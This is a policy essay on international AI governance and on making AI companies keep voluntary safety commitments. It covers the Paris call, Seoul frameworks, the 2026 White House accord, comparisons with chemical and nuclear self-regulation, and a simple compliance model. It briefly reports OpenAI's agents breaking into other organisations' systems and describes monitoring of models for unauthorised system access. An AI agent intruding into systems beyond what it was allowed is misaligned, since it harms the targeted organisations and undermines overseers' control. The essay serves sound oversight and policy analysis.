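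The ten Seoul countries are less united on political commitments. In November 2026, Canada and France joined Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Canada and France were the only Seoul countries among these six, and the United States did not sign. A convener that wants the Seoul governments to agree on a test method should probably keep the work with their technical institutes and not ask for a declaration.

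Talks between the United States and China suit a few narrow rules that neither side could safely follow alone, such as what to do when an AI agent attacks the other country's systems. The two governments' new incident channel fits this purpose. Agreeing on a detailed test method would be much harder, because a good test of hacking ability also reveals what the tester knows about hacking.

An American industry body would not fill the gap. Hassabis wanted his rules to cover every frontier model, wherever it was developed, but TechCentral notes that he did not explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. The founder of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, argues that security comes from broad access to models, which is close to the opposite of vetting them before release. Giving Chinese experts a seat might not change his mind, but the Authority would hear the argument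 before writing a rule that depends on his cooperation.

A globally inclusive forum can agree on definitions, incident categories and management processes, which change slowly and need wide use. It also gives a voice to countries that have no frontier developer but could be harmed by an AI agent's attack. Interest in this model grew in 2026. On 22 September, the EU and 21 countries called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reports. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed greater coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

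LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release testing and independent audits. This would give countries that now only bear the risk the power to block a product. The plan depends on the countries staying united when a developer threatens to withhold its newest model.

Australia is trying something similar alone. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the government's plans, announced in November 2026, to require every frontier AI company operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the rules. The government had not yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover. A company could also choose to stay out of the Australian market rather than comply.

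The Paris call mixed governments and companies in a way that fits none of the three models. Ten AI companies signed it, and their promises included permitting some independent testing and shutting systems down when something goes seriously wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic signed although their own government did not, but Google and Meta didn't. Cohere also signed, two months after Gomez had accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel. He may have found similar commitments easier to accept when six governments took part and his competitors had not written the rules alone.

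## Getting voluntary commitments kept

Ten AI companies promised in the Paris call to shut a system down when something goes seriously wrong. No law requires this, but a company can still have reasons to keep its word. Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy lead who now works at a think tank, gave several in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The biggest, he thinks, is that people use a product more readily when they trust its maker, and polls show that many people are sceptical of AI. Many staff also worry about the risks, partly because they see models before the public does. A voluntary promise can also have some legal force, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices and can act against a company that publicly commits to something and doesn't follow through.

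These reasons have to outweigh whatever the company would gain by breaking the promise.

### When it pays to keep a promise

Suppose a breach gains a company *g*, once. With probability *q* somebody detects it, and the company then loses *L* in every later period, through lost customers, departing staff or stricter treatment by governments. The company cares less about later losses, so it multiplies a loss next period by *d*, a loss the period after by *d*², and so on. The losses add up to *L*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise therefore pays if

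*g* ≤ *q* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

The table takes *g* = 10 and *L* = 2.

| Chance of detection (*q*) | Weight on the next period (*d*) | Expected loss from a breach | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | Breach |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14.4 | Compliance |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 | Breach |

When *d* is 0.9, a company does better by complying once the chance of detection passes about 56 percent. An inspector who raises that chance from 50 to 80 percent therefore changes the company's decision without any new penalty, but would not change the decision of a company that cares little about the future.

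The model assumes the company knows these numbers and cares only about its own gains and losses. If its managers would hate to cause an accident, *g* is smaller. The model also assumes that somebody detects the breach by the next period or never, that the gain comes only once, and that the loss lasts forever. The last assumption is probably the least realistic. If customers forgive the company after five periods, the expected loss in the middle row falls from 14.4 to 5.9, which is again less than the gain from breach.

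A race between developers can make voluntary commitments harder to keep. A company gains more from a breach if the first to release a model wins most of the customers. It cares less about later consequences if it may run out of money before they arrive, or if its managers believe the next two years will decide everything. Those consequences are also smaller if the breach puts the company so far ahead that customers can't do without it. Breaches are also hard to detect, because they may involve a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

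Inspection alone may then be too weak. With *d* at 0.7, even certain detection gives an expected loss of only 4.7. If *q* stays at 0.8, *L* has to rise from 2 to about 5.4 before compliance becomes the better choice. So a forum that wants its members to hold back during a race needs a way to penalize breaches as well as detect them, or it has to reduce the gain from a breach by getting competitors to hold back too.

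### What companies did about the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 had kept their commitments.

Researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using what companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

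The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the others. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on such commitments, but its members are also large developers that had more to document.

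Companies scored lowest on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure must be closer to correct, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which caps the average at 20.8 percent. The next weakest area, at 34.4 percent, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

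The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 83.9 percent on watermarking, higher than in any other area. The average across all companies was 92.2 percent because the other half made no such models and got most of their points automatically.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Most importantly for a convener, nobody can tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done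 without them. Wang and colleagues consider the lack of any monitoring a design flaw in the commitments. That seems right, since four researchers had to search hundreds of documents and still reached uncertain answers.

### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework by a set deadline, the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

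Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), up from three in August 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within days of the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline worked. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, were still missing from METR's list in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Some may have thought they had no frontier model to write about, which is a reason for a forum to say exactly who a commitment covers.

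Publishing a framework is only part of the promise. METR checked which frameworks contain conditions for stopping.

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both development and deployment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

Only half of the twelve published frameworks covered both parts of the Seoul promise, and these six came from fewer than a third of the signatories. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only seven include plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without such plans, a developer could test a model carelessly and conclude that it is below the threshold. Cohere's framework is mainly about harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophes. xAI and Magic rely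 heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft uses qualitative levels from low to critical. xAI also describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so it has not committed to using them.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

METR's table describes Anthropic's framework as it stood in December 2025. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also added published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

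Anthropic did this openly, so better detection would have made no difference. A company can usually rewrite a promise it wrote itself, and it probably loses less by announcing the change than by secretly breaking the promise.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous capability a few months later from a less careful one. However, the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to skip safety work. If every developer adopted it and none had a significant lead, nobody would pause. Each developer would also have to judge its own lead, often without knowing what its competitors had built in private.

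Developers do sometimes hold back without a joint agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. OpenAI was under investigation and its agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems, so its potential loss from another failure, *L* in the model, was unusually high.

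### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page text called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

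The accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

Trump's AI accord, which he called "morally binding", contains no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise it and creates no certification process (The National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). Tom Wheeler of Brookings objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they get (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

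The wording is also weak. The signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, as a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government points out in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire). Nobody can prove that a company has broken a statement of belief. In the official's reading, "will" covers only a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

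That is slightly too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the full text at length, and in it the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The FTC could cite that sentence against a company that appointed no auditor. It would have more trouble with a company that appointed a weak one, since the accord does not define terms such as "robust internal controls" or "alignment". The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials Trump set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy, so he would have to decide whether to prosecute companies he also works with.

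On 3 December, officials and the six companies made the accord more specific by agreeing on some dates. Besides hiring their auditors, the companies are to form their internal teams and announce a process for implementing controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, CNA reports. In early December, it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet these dates.

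Readers will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, which is progress. But the reported milestones do not include a date for finishing an audit or publishing its results, so a company could meet every reported deadline before its auditor had tested any controls.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries also promised to police themselves after a disaster, with quite different results.

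In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical manufacturers' association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. In the early years, the association did not require outside verification or expel members for failing to follow the codes.

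*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other US chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions data that plants must report to the government. Members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's reputation.

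This doesn't prove that joining made any company worse, since the companies that joined may have faced harder clean-ups. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to allow for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and still found that members' plants did worse on pollution than comparable non-member plants. But in a companion paper they found that members had considerably fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion is obvious and expensive for the company, while the public may never connect slightly higher emissions with a broken promise.

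American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every US company that operates a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO inspects and grades each plant about every two years, using teams that include experts from other operators. It does not publish the grades, but the operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

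INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it, and at the Peach Bottom plant its regular inspections were not enough until that regulator acted. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to deal with the managers responsible, and the company's top leadership changed.

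| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members of the trade association | Every US operator | Six companies |
| Inspection | No compulsory outside check | Regular visits by INPO teams | An auditor that each company chooses |
| Expulsion | Possible but unused | Possible, and likely to alarm the insurer and the regulator | No procedure |
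| Insurance | No direct link | Grades affect premiums | No link |
| Regulator behind the body | The EPA enforced pollution law but not the codes | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant | None named, though the FTC could act on deception |

US reactors became much more reliable after 1979, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same years. The case for INPO therefore depends more on its methods and on episodes like Peach Bottom than on a measured effect.

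Nuclear operators also had an easier problem. In the 1980s most of them were local monopolies that could pass safety costs on to customers, so a careful operator didn't lose business to a careless one. They also expected to run their reactors for decades. In the model, their *g* was low and their *d* was high before INPO did anything. AI developers compete for the same customers and may release several models in a year, so a body with INPO's powers would probably get less compliance from them, and one with only the powers of early Responsible Care would get even less.

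### What a forum can use

Precise wording is the easiest tool to use, and the others depend on it. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The accord could include a sentence such as, "By 31 March, each signatory will publish a report by an auditor that did not help design its controls, listing what the auditor tested and which faults remain." The wording should also fit the companies that sign. Several signatories in 2023 mostly didn't develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased models' weights made little sense for them.

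Public reporting makes broken commitments more likely to be detected and adds little work for the forum, because journalists, researchers and competitors do much of the checking. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report what it has done about each commitment six months after signing. A forum could publish the answers side by side, with a blank for any company that sent nothing. An index of this kind has tracked how well telecommunications and technology companies respect users' rights since 2015. According to a study cited by Wang and colleagues, it gave campaigners information they could use. Companies will still describe themselves favourably, and some security measures have to stay secret.

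An outside auditor can check those secret measures, but it is hard to decide who counts as an outsider. Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells such audits, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to examine only some of them, and then issues a favourable report. Desai warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could both fulfil the accord with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors and disclosure of their business ties before work begins. Her example is a good one, even though her company would benefit from stricter qualifications.

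If an auditor reports only to the company's board, it may find a serious fault without anyone outside the company hearing of it. According to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* in The News International, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. A forum with no agency to send reports to can at least require auditors to tell its secretariat when a company misses a deadline to fix a serious fault.

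Conditional commitments address developers' fear of being the only one to comply. A developer could promise to delay a model that passes a dangerous test if each of five named competitors makes the same promise and admits the same inspectors. This condition is better than one that depends on the developer having a lead, because an outsider can tell when it applies. One refusal would still release everyone, so a forum should attach conditions only to expensive commitments, such as delays, and make the rest unconditional, including telling victims about attacks.

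Sanctions on members work only if membership gives them something they would miss, such as warnings about new attacks. Cutting a company off from those warnings can harm everyone else too, so it may be better to publish the breach first, then suspend the company's vote, and expel it only if it refuses inspection. Members should agree on these steps before anyone breaks a promise, since it is awkward to invent a penalty for a colleague. Competition law limits what members can do together against an outsider, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

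Purchasing rules let someone outside the forum impose the penalty. A government or a large bank could buy models only from developers with a current audit, and cancel the contract if the developer breaks its commitment. In the model's third row, where compliance was worth only 3.7, a contract worth another 5 per period would raise *L* from 2 to 7 and the expected loss to about 13. Compliance would then be the better choice even in a race. Developers have to believe the threat, though. A ministry that has built its systems around one model may find an excuse not to cancel, so it should keep a second supplier ready.

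### Writing commitments into law

A legislature can make a company's own promise enforceable. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "comply with" the safety framework it publishes. A developer that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law, whereas before it risked only embarrassment.

The company still largely decides what its framework says, which gives it a reason to promise less. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's would become more visible but would not in itself be illegal. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that much in less than half an hour.

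Laws on auditing go further than the accord, which neither requires audits nor helps a developer's customers tell a qualified auditor from an unqualified one. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring note. The News International describes California as the first state to pass a law on audit standards, in September 2026.

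A forum can use this without waiting for Congress. Its members could promise to hire only auditors that California has validated, wherever the developer is based, and to give their customers the same report that Illinois receives. The forum would then avoid a long argument over auditors' qualifications, and a member that hired an auditor California hadn't validated would have broken a clear rule. How well this works depends on how strict California's validation turns out to be, which no one could know in late 2026 because it was too new.

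### Do voluntary bodies delay regulation?

Critics fear that a voluntary commitment gives politicians an excuse to do nothing. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, summarised the accord as "We agree not to be regulated", according to Nautilus. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, at the accord's release event, the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law over time.

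The 2023 commitments also give the critics some support. The Biden administration announced them together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It issued the order, but a later administration rescinded it. In October 2026, Congress was still considering a frontier AI law.

Defenders reply that voluntary bodies work out what a law should contain. For example, Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised to write their own in 2024, and by the end of 2025 both the EU Code and SB 53 called for developers to have one. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, includes many of the accord's principles, such as independent evaluation and stronger company governance. Legislators writing these rules in 2022 would have had almost no practice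 to draw on.

Both sides can be right, and the record doesn't show which effect is larger. Congress has failed to pass many technology laws even when no voluntary commitment was in place. California passed SB 53 after most leading developers had signed the Seoul text, so voluntary commitments don't stop a legislature that wants to act. The objection is stronger at the federal level, where the administration has openly chosen cooperation instead of regulation.

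The defenders' reply also depends on what the body publishes. A legislator learns very little from six companies that meet regularly but keep their methods, audit results and failures to themselves. A forum that publishes its test methods and the reasons its members missed deadlines gives the legislator tests to copy and some warning of what won't work.

A forum can use its founding text to guard against delay. It can give each commitment an expiry date, so that members must renew it in public, and send the relevant legislature a draft law with the same content. It can also ask members to promise not to oppose a law on the grounds that it requires what they have already signed up to. If a developer refuses, the other members learn something about how burdensome it expects the promise to be.
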